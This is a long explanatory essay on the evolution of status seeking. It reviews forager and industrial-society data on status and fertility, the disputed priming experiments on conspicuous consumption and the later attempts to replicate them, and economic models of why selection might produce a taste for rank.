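High-status men had more surviving children mainly because more were born to them. Their children were only slightly more likely to survive, and only in polygynous societies. This suggests that traits that help men gain status evolved more because they brought matings than because they helped men raise children. The evidence is indirect, though, since many children in these societies die from causes no father could prevent.

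Rank is far more strongly linked to mating success in other male primates than in men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi give a figure of 0.80 for these primates on a transformed scale, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The two scales hardly differ for small values. The primate figure is for mating success, while the overall human figure combines several outcomes, but the human correlation for mating success alone was still no higher than 0.20.

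A weak correlation can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose that men who want status one standard deviation more than average end up 0.3 standard deviations higher in status, and that status really does cause the extra children. These men would then have 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057 standard deviations more surviving children. If men have five surviving children on average, with a standard deviation of three, that is about 0.17 of a child, or 3.4 per cent more than average. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the variation in the desire is heritable, and that the desire makes no difference to women's reproduction. The average desire then rises each generation by

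½ × 0.3 × 0.034 ≈ 0.005 standard deviations

At that rate it would rise by a full standard deviation in about 200 generations, or 5,000 years. These inputs are invented, and the rise would be slower if ambitious men also took more risks and died younger. But the example shows that a correlation of 0.19 is large enough to matter.

### How Tsimane men turn rank into children

The Tsimane of Bolivia hunt, forage and grow crops, and no formal government has authority over them. In *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition*, the anthropologist Christopher von Rueden and colleagues first measured rank there by having other Tsimane men rate 57 men on how respected they were, how much influence they had in the community, how often they got their way in a group and whether they would win a fight.

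In *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (2011), von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan asked how rank could lead to children. Von Rueden contrasted "the aggressive bully" with "the charming Statesman" in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*. Dominant men, defined as those likely to win a fight, had more children within marriage than other men of their age. Prestigious men, who had more influence in the community, also had more children within marriage, and fewer of their children died.

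The researchers examined four possible paths from status to more children: more sexual partners, wives who were younger or better connected, more people to cooperate with, and deference from rivals. The strongest path was through the wife's age. Prestigious men married women who had their first child earlier, which gives a woman more years to have others. Dominant men had no such advantage. Both types of men had more support from allies and more deference from competitors, but other people didn't give them more food or goods than they gave anyone else.

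Dominant and prestigious men also had more affairs, so counting only the children born within their marriages may miss some of their offspring. Counts can also be too high. *Androgen Receptor Gene Polymorphism, Aggression, and Reproduction in Tanzanian Foragers and Pastoralists* relied on men's own reports of their children, and it notes that other men may have fathered some of those children. Women also may not simply prefer dominant men. In the same research, many women among the Datoga, a herding people, wanted to avoid taller and larger husbands because such men might be dangerously violent.

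### Women and other mammals

Most of this research leaves out women. Von Rueden told UC Santa Barbara that Tsimane women tend to be shy around men they aren't related to, which made it hard for a 30-year-old man to interview them. Women do compete for status, and in many nonindustrial societies they have important roles in settling disputes and making decisions, but researchers have measured how women's status affects their reproduction much less often.

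There is much more evidence about other female mammals. *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2021) combined 444 effect sizes from 187 studies of 86 species. High-ranking females generally reproduced more successfully, and rank affected how many offspring they produced more than how long they survived. Rank mattered about equally in different environments, although the researchers had expected it to matter most where food was scarce. It made the most difference in species such as meerkats, where a single dominant female breeds and the others help to raise her young. Women don't live in groups of that kind, so the average for mammals is a poor guide to how much women gain from status. That average is also probably too high, because positive results are more likely to be published than null ones, and Shivani and colleagues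 found signs of this bias in their data. The corresponding test on the studies of men found no significant publication bias.

Status can't make much difference where everyone has about the same number of children. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, compared records of 80,223 people in 90 societies with data on 49 other mammal species. Their measure of inequality is zero when individuals differ only as much as chance would produce if all had the same underlying rate of reproduction, and it rises as a few individuals produce more of the offspring. Men were less unequal than males of most other mammal species, while women were about as unequal as other female mammals. The result for men helps to explain why rank has less effect on how many offspring they have than it does for male monkeys and apes. The result for women gives no reason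 to think that they had less to compete for than other female mammals.

One explanation for the low inequality among men is that human children need food, land and attention from their fathers, who have to divide these among them. Suppose a man has twice as much land as his neighbour and marries two women. Each wife has as much land for her children as the neighbour's only wife. The man may still have more surviving children than his neighbour, but if land limits how many survive, marrying the second wife gains him little. A male elephant seal gives his pups nothing, so he has nothing to divide when he mates with many females. Ross and colleagues found that men in polygynous societies were less unequal than males of polygynous mammal species. They had no direct measure of how much children's survival depended on their fathers' resources, so other explanations remain open, such as rules that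 restrict how many wives a man can take.

### The apparent reversal in industrial societies

By the 1980s, high status no longer seemed to lead to more children. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) argued that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success or measured ability had fewer children. The exception was the generations that had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining noted that sociobiologists cited these generations most often. Vining considered the general pattern a serious problem for the idea that people use favourable conditions to spread their genes. It is much less of a problem if people execute adaptations, since a desire that evolved before modern contraception can persist after it stops leading to more births.

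Historical data broadly support the view that the link between status and number of children reversed when birth rates fell. In *From large, wealthy families to childless success?*, an early analysis of more than 300 samples, Scheidel, Skirbekk and Kohler found that high-status people had about 17 per cent more children than low-status people before the fall, and about 30 per cent fewer afterwards. In *Fertility trends by social status*, Skirbekk (2008) compared different kinds of status and found that people with high incomes or high-class occupations went from having more children than others to having fewer or about the same number. Educated people had fewer children than others throughout the comparable records, which begin in the early twentieth century.

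The earlier half of this history is disputed. Martin Dribe and Francesco Scalone analysed censuses covering 116 million married women in 91 countries. According to Population Europe's *Fertility Behaviours and Socio-Economic Status*, they found that the highest-status families already had slightly fewer children before birth rates fell. *Socio-economic status and fertility decline*, a study of five communities in Europe and North America, also found no general rule that the upper classes had more children within marriage. Status could still have helped men reproduce. If poor men were more likely to stay single, or rich men to remarry or take several wives, data on married women would miss much of the benefit.

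Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing of Swedish men and women*, used national registers covering several decades to compare the total incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 with how many children they had. Richer men had more children in every generation. The poorest men averaged fewer than 1.5 children, while men with higher incomes averaged well over 2. Among women born in 1940, those with higher incomes had fewer children, but in later generations they had more. Part of that change depends on what counts as income, because Sweden pays child allowances to mothers by default, so having children can raise a woman's income. When Kolk counted only earnings from work, the results for men hardly changed, but the positive relation for women was weaker and appeared later.

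Much of the difference comes from how many people have no children at all. Suppose that fathers average 2.3 children whether they are rich or poor, but that 35 per cent of poor men are childless and only 15 per cent of rich men. Poor men will then average about 1.5 children and rich men just under 2. Sweden is close to this pattern, though richer men there were also more likely to have a third or fourth child. Kolk, in *Income and fertility*, suggests that a growing group of poorer people cannot find partners and start families. *Evidence from Finland and Sweden on the relationship between early-life diseases* reports that 37.4 per cent of the least educated men in Finland were childless, compared with 27.7 per cent of all men there.

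Education has different effects on men and women. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* found that men in Japan with university degrees were more likely than other men to have children in every generation except the oldest, born in 1943–1947. Women born between 1956 and 1970 were less likely to have children if they had a degree, but the difference was no longer significant among those born in 1971–1975. *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019* cites a comparison of 15 European countries in which the most educated women averaged 0.36 fewer children than the least educated. In the Nordic countries other than Finland, that gap had vanished for women born in the early 1970s. What a woman studies can matter more than how long she studies. Swedish midwives born in the late 1950s averaged 2.39 children, while women with arts training at a similar level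 averaged 1.65. Differences in status seem unlikely to explain that gap.

Counting children too early can also mislead researchers. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* found that Norwegian men who scored higher on tests of mental ability had children later than other men but ended up with more, so an early count would have shown them with fewer.

Vining's reversal therefore holds for some measures of status and some people, especially educated women in much of the twentieth century, but not for status in rich countries generally. Sweden may be unusual, because its parental leave and public childcare make it easier to combine work and children. Kolk acknowledges that in most rich countries during the twentieth century, both men and women with higher incomes tended to have fewer children. But von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies of modern industrial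 societies in which wealthier men had modestly more children, again mainly because poorer men were more often childless.

### Whether status causes the extra children

Status and children could be correlated because having children, or marrying, raises a man's status. Employers may pay fathers more, for example, which would strengthen the relation Kolk found among Swedish men. Among the Tsimane, a man gains relatives and allies through his wife. Von Rueden's dissertation, *The acquisition of social status by males in small-scale human societies* (2011), found that support from allies was the best predictor of respect, influence and getting one's way. Marrying early may therefore give a man both more influence, through his in-laws, and more children. Researchers can begin to separate these possibilities by following the same men for years, as the dissertation did to study how men acquire status.

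Health could explain both high status and having more children. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that high-status men had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and were less likely to have respiratory illnesses. Status may protect men's health, or healthy men may find it easier to gain status. Michael Gurven, who worked on the study of Tsimane men and a later one of women, made a similar point about mothers, telling UC Santa Barbara that "perhaps healthier people just have healthier children". Physical strength presents a similar problem. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* found that, of several masculine traits, only strength and muscularity were consistently associated with both more mating and more reproduction. Strong men may have more children because they win rank, or because they hunt better and attract women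 whatever their rank. If health or strength fully explains the link between status and children, selection would favour that trait rather than the desire for status.

Even if high status leads to more children among living foragers, it might not have done so among ancestral ones. Many of today's foragers live in places that farmers didn't want, which may have made them more egalitarian than their ancestors, so status could have mattered more in the past than the figure of 0.18 suggests. Contact with outsiders has also changed these societies. Some of the foragers and gardeners in von Rueden and Jaeggi's sample are monogamous partly because of Christianity, and whether influential Tsimane men have more children varies with their village's distance from the market town.

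Part of the desire for status may be older than any human society. High rank increases matings far more in other male primates than in men. If our ape ancestors resembled those primates, selection favoured striving for dominance long before there were humans, and a modest benefit since then could have maintained it. The desire for prestige can't be that old if Henrich and Gil-White are right that only humans have prestige, so the evidence from foragers matters most for explaining that desire.

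## Whether conspicuous spending is a mating display

Even if selection left people with a desire for rank, that doesn't explain why a man would pursue it by buying a Swiss watch. The economist Thorstein Veblen offered an explanation in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that where people can accumulate property, wealth earns respect, but only if others know about it. People make their wealth visible by buying expensive things they don't need, which Veblen called conspicuous consumption. Others then copy the spending of the class above them, so even a man who has to spend four months' salary on a watch can pick up the habit from the rich. Veblen believed in human instincts, but his explanation doesn't depend on genes, because it would work just as well if people learned from those around them that wealth earns respect.

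Some evolutionary psychologists think that luxury goods help men attract mates, as the tail helps peacocks. A woman must go through pregnancy to have a child, and for most of human history she also had to nurse it, while a man can father a child with very little effort. Women therefore lose more by choosing a mate badly, so they should be choosier and men should compete to be chosen. *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, a survey of 14,399 people, confirmed that women care more than men about a partner's financial prospects. If showy spending is evidence of those prospects, or of the abilities behind them, selection could have favoured men who were inclined to it.

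This account makes predictions that Veblen's does not. It predicts that men, but not women, will spend more on things other people can see when they have potential partners in mind. It also predicts that women will find men who spend this way more attractive.

### Experiments with imaginary dates

In *Blatant Benevolence and Conspicuous Consumption*, Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments with 694 students. The first involved 89 men and 70 women. Half of them looked at photographs of three attractive people of the opposite sex, picked one and wrote for up to three minutes about a perfect first date. The other half wrote about the best weather for walking along an ordinary street. They all then stated how much they would spend on a car, a watch, a phone, a holiday in Europe and dinner for a group of friends. The dating exercise made the men willing to spend more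 but had no effect on the women.

The second experiment used a romantic story instead of photographs. The story made men want to spend more on the same showy items, and less on toiletries, headache medicine and other things people use in private. The third experiment repeated the result for showy items and found that romance made both sexes more willing to give money to charity in public. The fourth measured only willingness to help others.

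In the first three experiments, the prime raised men's showy spending by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the prime had no effect, the probabilities of differences at least that large would be 0.053, 0.031 and 0.040. Psychologists usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05, so one result narrowly missed the threshold and the other two narrowly met it.

Sundie, Kenrick and colleagues (2011), in *Peacocks, Porsches, and Thorstein Veblen*, asked which men use conspicuous spending as a mating display. Peacocks don't help raise their chicks, so the researchers expected the comparison with peacocks to fit men who wanted casual sex better than men who wanted a wife. In their first experiment, 91 men and 152 women saw pictures of either supposed members of a dating service or campus dormitories. They then divided an imaginary $2,000 among 36 products, from designer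 sunglasses to a toaster oven. The dating pictures led men with favourable attitudes to casual sex to choose showier products, but had no clear effect on other men.

In the second experiment, 107 men considered two wallets that each cost $29. One was a replica of a wallet by Coach, a luxury brand, and the other had a cheap retailer's name on the front. A romantic story made men who were open to casual sex keener on the replica but not on the other wallet. These men seem to have wanted other people to mistake the replica for a luxury wallet. They knew it was cheap, so they can't have wanted it for the pleasure of owning a fine one.

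The third experiment compared a story about a holiday fling with one about the start of a committed relationship. Among men open to casual sex, the fling story raised showy spending by 0.97 points on a nine-point scale and the commitment story raised it by 0.51. Only the first increase was significant, and Sundie and colleagues concluded that men spend showily to attract short-term partners in particular. That conclusion is too strong, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 and the two stories may have had much the same effect.

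Neither set of experiments explains why women buy luxuries, although women's products account for more than half of luxury spending in the United States. *Conspicuous Consumption, Relationships, and Rivals* (Wang and Griskevicius, 2014) suggests that a woman can use a designer handbag to warn other women that her partner is devoted to her. In one of its five experiments, women read a story in which they imagined another woman flirting with their date, then drew a brand's logo on pictures of a handbag, a shoe, a T-shirt and a car. They drew the logos about twice as large as women who had read other stories did.

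In another experiment, Wang and Griskevicius gave 75 female students five dollars each and let them buy one-dollar raffle tickets for a $200 luxury shopping trip. Women who had imagined being alone with a rival who had just tried to kiss their date spent $3.88 on average, compared with $2.62 for those who had imagined being back beside the date and $2.19 for those who had imagined failing an exam. This fits a display meant for rivals, but the averages are imprecise because each group had only about 25 women.

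### Attempts to repeat the results

*Romance, Risk, and Replication* (Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues, 2015) combined the published experiments on romantic primes, spending and risk-taking. It found strong evidence of publication bias, p-hacking (trying several analyses and reporting the ones that come out significant), or both. Shanks and colleagues then ran eight new experiments, with more than 1,600 participants in total, and reproduced none of the effects.

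According to Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016), the average effect across the new experiments was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.11). The effects on men's spending in the original experiments were about four times the upper end of that range.

Replication Index also examined a larger set of 92 studies from 36 articles. The strength of their results suggests that the typical study had about a 66 per cent chance of reaching significance, and that figure is probably too high if null results are missing. Yet 90 per cent of the studies reported a significant result, and the rest treated a nearly significant result as support. Replication Index found none of the 36 articles credible.

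One of its tests checks whether results agree too closely. Each result is converted to a z-score, its distance from zero in units of its sampling error. Chance alone should give the z-scores of independent studies a variance of at least 1. The three results for men's showy spending in Griskevicius and colleagues convert to about 1.94, 2.16 and 2.05, which have a variance of only 0.01. Chance would produce agreement that close about once in 80 times. Three results are too few to prove anything, and they are a selection from the many in the paper, but they fit the wider pattern.

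Sundie and three colleagues defended the original work in 2018, arguing that romantic primes depend heavily on context and that Shanks and colleagues had included participants as old as 60 and people who weren't heterosexual. They also objected to combining such different outcomes in one analysis. Shanks and Vadillo replied in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed* (2019) that only 12 of 235 participants in two of their experiments had described themselves as homosexual, and that leaving them out did not change the results. In their largest experiment, the prime had no effect at any age. They added that other kinds of priming vary little between laboratories, citing a test of money-related primes in 36 laboratories. They answered the objection to combining outcomes by pointing out that their critics had used the same set of studies in their own analysis.

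Shanks and Vadillo make the stronger argument. Much of the evidence that context matters, such as the finding that primes affect men and women differently, came from the experiments in dispute, so it can't explain why those experiments failed to replicate. But much of their new data, from 1,600 participants in total, isn't directly about luxury. The largest experiment, with 650 participants, measured how strongly people avoid losses, and others measured risky driving, gambling and sexual risk-taking.

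The failures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that imagining a romance for a few minutes makes men want showier things. They don't rule out that men spend more showily during a real courtship, which may last months and involve someone they hope to impress. Testing that would require tracking men's actual purchases as they start and end relationships.

Researchers continue to report positive results. Dolan (2025), in *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women*, reported that romantic cues made men more likely than women to persist with a bad investment. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds romantic cues reduce self-control and increase risky behavior* describes another positive result. Neither study is about luxury goods, and given this field's history, new positive findings need independent replication before they count as strong evidence.

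The research on women has had a similar setback. In one of the original experiments, 69 women read about a couple at a party and rated the man as more devoted if his partner wore designer clothes, by 5.40 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Tunca and Yanar (2020), in *Women's Luxury Products as Signals to Other Women*, repeated this twice, with 250 and 255 women, after registering their methods and predictions in advance. The first study named real brands, and the ratings did not differ significantly whether the partner had a Louis Vuitton handbag and Tiffany jewellery or items from H&M and Zara. The second described unnamed designer goods, as in the original experiment, and women rated the man as slightly less devoted if his partner had them. The pooled results showed no significant effect either way.

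FORRT's *Conspicuous Consumption, Relationships, and Rivals*, an entry in a database of replications, lists Tunca and Yanar's study as the only recorded attempt to replicate Wang and Griskevicius's work, and as a failure. Tunca and Yanar didn't repeat the logo or raffle experiments. But if a woman's handbag doesn't make other women think her partner is devoted to her, it can't deter them in the way Wang and Griskevicius proposed.

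### What people infer from a luxury purchase

Experiments that ask people to judge a stranger don't depend on priming. In their fourth experiment, Sundie and colleagues described a 32-year-old analyst with a business degree and a salary of $80,000, who had just bought either a Honda Civic for $15,655 or a Porsche Boxster for $58,000. The 252 women who read about him found him somewhat more desirable as a date (by 0.29 standard deviations) if he had bought the Porsche, but no more desirable as a husband. They were also much more likely to think the Porsche buyer was interested in casual sex, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. When 156 men read about a woman, her choice of car didn't affect how desirable they found her.

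Both men earned the same, so women could learn from the Porsche only how its owner chose to spend his income. The man with the Civic would have had about $42,000 more left over. That may explain why the Porsche didn't make its owner more attractive as a potential husband, even though women want husbands with good financial prospects.

*Men's Conspicuous Consumption Is Associated With Reproductive Strategies but Not Physiological Characteristics* (2024) tested the comparison with animal ornaments more directly. Its two studies varied the size and colouring of luxury products, because male ornaments vary in the same ways. Both features changed what people thought about the owner's interest in brief affairs, committed relationships and parenthood, but not what they thought about his body. People took the products as a sign that he wanted attention and was putting effort into finding partners.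 A peacock's tail, if it is an honest signal, should reveal the bird's physical condition, so luxury products are less like the tail than the comparison suggests.

Sundie and colleagues called women's judgement of the Porsche owner accurate, but their evidence was that romantic primes affected men open to casual sex. Griskevicius and colleagues had found that, without a prime, attitudes to casual sex generally made no significant difference to how much men wanted to spend on showy things. Women may therefore be drawing on a stereotype. Tunca and Yanar's participants also drew a consistent inference from luxuries. They put the chance that a woman's partner had paid at 54 per cent for designer goods and 29 per cent for unbranded ones. People could have learned to make such inferences from experience or films, so the inferences aren't evidence that people evolved to read meaning into luxury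 goods.

### Whether luxury spending meets the criteria

Griskevicius and colleagues list four criteria for a costly signal of this kind. It must be easy for others to observe, it must be costly, it must indicate an important quality in the sender, and it must bring a reproductive advantage, such as better access to desirable mates.

For sexual selection to work, women must notice differences in how showily men spend and consistently prefer some men because of them when choosing the fathers of their children. A watch is easy to notice, but most of the experiments used students of around 20, who may want something different when they come to have children.

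The watch costs money, but a rich man who buys one may live just as long and raise just as many children. It can still be an honest signal, because honesty depends on what a poorer man would lose by buying it. But observers can't see the buyer's bank account. The same model might cost one man a week's salary and another four months', and a man who buys on credit can make his impression before he has to pay. Replicas such as the $29 wallet are a worse problem, because almost anyone can afford one.

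It is also unclear what quality the watch indicates. Researchers have suggested wealth, intelligence, ambition, courage, health and unspecified good genes. A woman might use showy spending as a rough guide to all of these, but this would help her only if she had no better way to judge a man. With so many candidates, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim.

None of these experiments addressed the last criterion, since the researchers recorded intentions, ratings, drawings and raffle tickets, and didn't count partners or children. Richer Swedish men have more children, but that finding is about income, and money spent on a watch can't be spent on a family. Even if showy spenders had more children, attracting women might not be the reason, because high rank can also bring allies, deference, and help during illness or with raising children.

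A trait that met all four criteria today could still be too recent to be an adaptation. Most foragers whom anthropologists have studied live in small groups, move often, share food and store little of it. A woman in such a group has usually known a man for years, or can ask someone who has, so she has little need to judge him by a display. He also has little wealth to display. Kohn and Mithen proposed in 1999 that men made some of the large, impractical prehistoric hand axes to attract mates, which would make luxury goods very old. Nowell and Chang reviewed the evidence ten years later and concluded that hand axes varied in shape for many reasons, which differed between times and places.

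Some proponents would answer that selection produced the desire to display, not the spending. The economist Gianni De Fraja, for example, placed the origin of this desire before humans spread out of Africa. This view is more plausible, since a forager could show off his hunting or generosity instead of wealth. But evidence that men buy Porsches can't show that the desire evolved to attract mates, because a general desire for admiration would lead to the same purchases.

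### Other reasons to buy the watch

Rank among other men is one such reason. Griskevicius and colleagues describe the potlatch, a custom of the Kwakiutl people of north-western North America in which chiefs competed to give away or even burn their own possessions, and often went deeply into debt. The chief who could bear the greatest loss gained the highest rank, and other chiefs were an important part of the audience.

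People also buy expensive things to belong. If every senior man in an office wears a Swiss watch, a newcomer may buy one so that his colleagues accept him. Some buyers want to stand apart instead, which gives companies a reason to keep luxury goods scarce. Porsche limits how many cars it makes even though it has a waiting list. Many buyers simply like fast, comfortable cars.

Researchers who study cultural evolution, the change in habits and beliefs that people learn from one another, would add that people copy those who are successful or admired. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, people prefer to learn about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants from those with a reputation for success. The same tendency could spread luxury watches, since someone who copies an admired man can't always tell which of his habits earned him the admiration. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically that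 copying can produce a runaway process like the one Fisher described for the peacock. People learn a display from those they admire and also learn to admire whoever displays the most, so the display can keep growing without becoming more informative.

These explanations predict different things about the man with the watch. If he bought it to attract women, he should lose interest in such purchases once he has a partner and wants no other. If he bought it to gain rank or acceptance among his colleagues, he should care about it just as much after he marries, and most when they can see it. If he was copying people he admires, his taste should change when theirs does. Purchase records from before and after men marry or change jobs would distinguish these explanations better than experiments with imaginary dates can.

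Selection still plays a part in all of these explanations, because the wish for admiration and the tendency to copy admired people may both be adaptations, though neither is specific to luxury goods or courtship.

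## Why selection would build a taste for status instead of a wish to spread genes

Several economists have built models to explain why selection would give people a wish for admiration instead of a wish for descendants. Their main answer is that someone who wants only descendants may not know how to get them. If he did know, he would seek admiration only when it helped him raise children, and he would not spend four months' salary on a watch unless it led to more offspring. Selection should then favour him over a neighbour who simply likes being admired.

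### When a taste does better than a goal

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagined an individual who must accept or reject a single opportunity, such as food that a jealous rival is guarding. Selection depends on whether he succeeds, which might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. His chance of success is p if he accepts and q if he rejects. He knows neither number, but he estimates each from a noisy clue.

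He also inherits two values. One is the value he puts on success, which Samuelson and Swinkels set at 1. The other, y, is the value he puts on accepting, whatever comes of it. If y is above zero, he likes eating for its own sake. He accepts when

y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

Selection favours the value of y that most often leads to success.

If the individual fully understands cause and effect, the best y is zero. He should value success alone, because a liking for the food would sometimes make him eat when eating was a mistake. If he misjudges his situation, the best y is usually not zero. It satisfies

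average of (p − q), over the cases where he estimates p − q to be −y, = 0

In those cases his taste and his estimate cancel out, so he is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If accepting were still the better choice on average, selection would favour a slightly stronger taste, which would lead him to accept.

In one of their examples, rejecting always gives a one-third chance of success. The chance of success from accepting varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the individual sees it accurately. His clue about rejecting is worthless, since it is equally likely to suggest any chance from 0 to 1. The best taste is then y = 1/3. Without it he succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the same as if he always accepted. With it he succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. Someone who knew the true chance from rejecting would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time and would need no taste, so the taste recovers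 a little under half of the success he loses by not knowing that chance.

The result depends on Samuelson and Swinkels's assumption that a person uses the same rule to interpret every clue, however reliable the clue is. If people could inherit a separate, accurate rule for each kind of clue, valuing success would be enough. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that human judgement is bound to be coarse compared with the range of situations people face.

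They argue that selection can adjust a taste far more easily than it can build in knowledge. Some people like carrots a little more than others do, and selection can favour whichever degree of liking leads to the most offspring, however complicated the reason. Evolving an inborn understanding of vitamin A, how it affects the body and how those effects change the number of births would take vastly more trial and error. A person also couldn't work this out from experience in time to use it.

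This argument is convincing for food, but less so for status. In the model, a taste for an action makes up for what a person fails to understand about it, so someone who understands the action's value doesn't need the taste, even if the action is very valuable. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex, and know that courtship leads to it, don't need to enjoy courtship. By the same reasoning, people who like food, sex and safety, and can see that rank brings them, don't need to enjoy rank. Samuelson and Swinkels even suggest that people judge social matters relatively well.

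A taste for status would therefore have been useful only if our ancestors tended to underestimate the benefits of status. This is plausible because many of those benefits come late and are hard to trace. Among the Tsimane, influential men had more children mainly because their wives started having children earlier. An 18-year-old man deciding whether to work for his neighbours' respect could hardly have known that.

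### What one lifetime can't teach

The economist Arthur Robson puts more weight on how little anyone can learn about reproduction from personal experience. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare two ways of life. Each produces either one or two offspring, and the probability of two is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Suppose an individual who cares only about offspring tries each once, adopts whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. That individual ends up with the better way of life only two-thirds of the time, while one born preferring it always chooses it.

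Leaving aside the trials themselves, the experimenter can expect 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, and the individual with the inborn preference can expect 5/3, or about 1.67. Even this small difference doubles the ratio of individuals with the preference to experimenters about every ten generations.

Animals can learn very well when they get enough attempts. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes an experiment in which great tits chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The birds came within 5 per cent of the best possible result. Nobody has enough children to learn about reproduction in this way. Robson compares the problem to that of designing the chess program Deep Blue, which couldn't calculate every line of play to the end of the game. Such a program uses a score for each piece, which its programmers can base on the results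 of many finished games. A program that scored only checkmate, the object of the game, would have little to guide its early moves.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, turned this into a general model. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food where food is scarce, stay the same long enough for selection to shape tastes to fit them. Other facts, such as where the food is today, are local, and only the individual can discover them. Rayo and Robson proved that, under certain conditions, a person makes the best use of both kinds of information if he values offspring plus a built-in term that depends on his actions.

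In their simplest example, the individual chooses an amount x of some activity, and his fitness falls with the square of the distance between x and an unknown ideal. The ancestral record points to an amount s, and his own experience points to t. If λ is the share of the total precision that belongs to the ancestral record, the best choice is

x = λs + (1 − λ)t

He will make this choice if he maximizes

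expected offspring − [λ/(1 − λ)] (x − s)²

Suppose that x is the number of hours a week a man spends winning his neighbours' respect. The ancestral record favours ten hours, his own experience favours four, and λ, the weight on the ancestral record, is 0.75. The best choice is then 8.5 hours. To choose that, he must feel a pull towards ten hours that has three times the weight of his own judgement about offspring.

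In both models, the individual still values reproductive success, and the taste for status is added to that. The wish for offspring drops out only in the limit as λ approaches 1, where personal experience is worthless by comparison and the built-in term determines everything. The models are therefore better at explaining why people want status as well as children than why someone would want status instead of children.

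The taste for status should also be stronger if the benefits of rank were more constant. Rayo and Robson describe hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall. Approaching a large carnivore has almost always been a bad idea, while crossing a river is often worthwhile, so it makes sense to leave rivers to the hiker's judgement. Fighting for rank may be more like crossing a river, since warriors had more surviving children among the Yanomamö but not among the Waorani. Being respected may have benefited people more consistently.

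### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that seeking rank adds 0.5 children on average. A young man can't observe this average and has only his own experience, which is equally likely to suggest that seeking rank would add 1.5 children or subtract 0.5. These impressions are right on average, but he can learn nothing from them about his own prospects.

A man who aims only at having children follows his impression and seeks rank half the time, so he gains 0.25 children on average. A man who likes rank enough to seek it whatever his experience suggests gains the full 0.5. The first man gains less because he doesn't know the true average or that his impressions are worthless. If he knew both, he would always seek rank and would also gain 0.5.

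The taste for status loses its advantage if experience is a good enough guide. Suppose men's impressions are always correct, and rank would give half of men 1.5 more children and the other half 0.5 fewer. A man who aims at children then seeks rank only when it will give him more of them, and gains 0.75 children on average, while a man with the taste still gains 0.5. If impressions are correct for some men and worthless for the rest, the taste does better as long as they are correct for fewer than half of men.

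Now suppose conditions change and seeking rank leaves a man with 0.5 fewer children on average. The man with the taste keeps seeking it and loses 0.5. If the other man's impressions shift with the average, so that they now indicate a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 1.5, he seeks rank half the time and loses 0.25 on average. Once the evidence is clear he will stop altogether, but the man who simply likes rank will continue. Selection would weaken the taste, but only over many generations.

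### Why people would compare themselves with others

These models would explain a taste for sugar or warmth just as well. Status is different because it is relative, so a person can lose it while their own circumstances stay the same. Economists have offered several reasons why selection might make people care how they compare with others.

One reason is that other people's behaviour is informative. Samuelson (2004), in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, showed that selection can favour a concern with how much others consume because it makes up for incomplete information about the environment. If everyone else is eating more, they may know something about the coming winter. Rayo and Robson's model gives a similar result when one person chooses after watching another. If the ancestral record and each person's own experience are equally precise, the second person should give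 two-thirds of the weight to the first person's choice and one-third to his own experience, because that choice already combines the first person's experience with the ancestral record.

But this is a reason to match other people, and status-seekers want to surpass them. Rayo and Becker (2005) come closer to explaining that in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*. They treat happiness as a tool for comparing options, and assume that it has a maximum and a minimum and that people can't detect small differences in it. Under these limits, the most useful kind of happiness jumps from low to high at a threshold, which should be the result a person could expect from his best choice.

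Suppose a careful search yields 10 kilograms of fruit in an ordinary season and a lazy search yields 7, ignoring luck. A good season adds 5 kilograms to each and a drought subtracts 5. If happiness always jumped at 10 kilograms, both searches would feel good in a good season and bad in a drought, so in those seasons people couldn't learn from the feeling which search is better. If happiness instead jumps at the average that careful neighbours bring home, the careful search feels better in every season, because the weather affects everyone alike and the comparison removes its effect. Rayo and Becker thus derive a desire to keep up with or surpass others, even though only the amount of fruit affects survival.

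Some evidence from brains suggests that rewards are relative in this way. Robson describes work by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz on neurons in monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. When the choice was between B and C, many of the neurons responded more to the signal for B. When it was between A and B, they responded to A much as they had to B before, and to B as they had to C. Their responses depended on which of the two rewards was better. This supports relative valuation, but it isn't evidence about comparisons between individuals.

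Rayo and Becker also predict that people get used to their position. In one version, a person's threshold for feeling content is his own last result plus the change in his neighbours' average. If he had 8 last season while they averaged 10, and they now average 12, he needs 10. A long-standing gap bothers him less than a new one. The man with the watch should soon stop enjoying it, and if his colleagues buy better ones, he will need more to feel as content as before.

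None of this explains why he wants other people to see the watch, because he could compare himself with them in private. De Fraja proposes that sexual selection made visible consumption satisfying in itself. That would explain why he wants an audience, but it depends on the idea that such spending evolved as a mating display, for which the evidence is weak.

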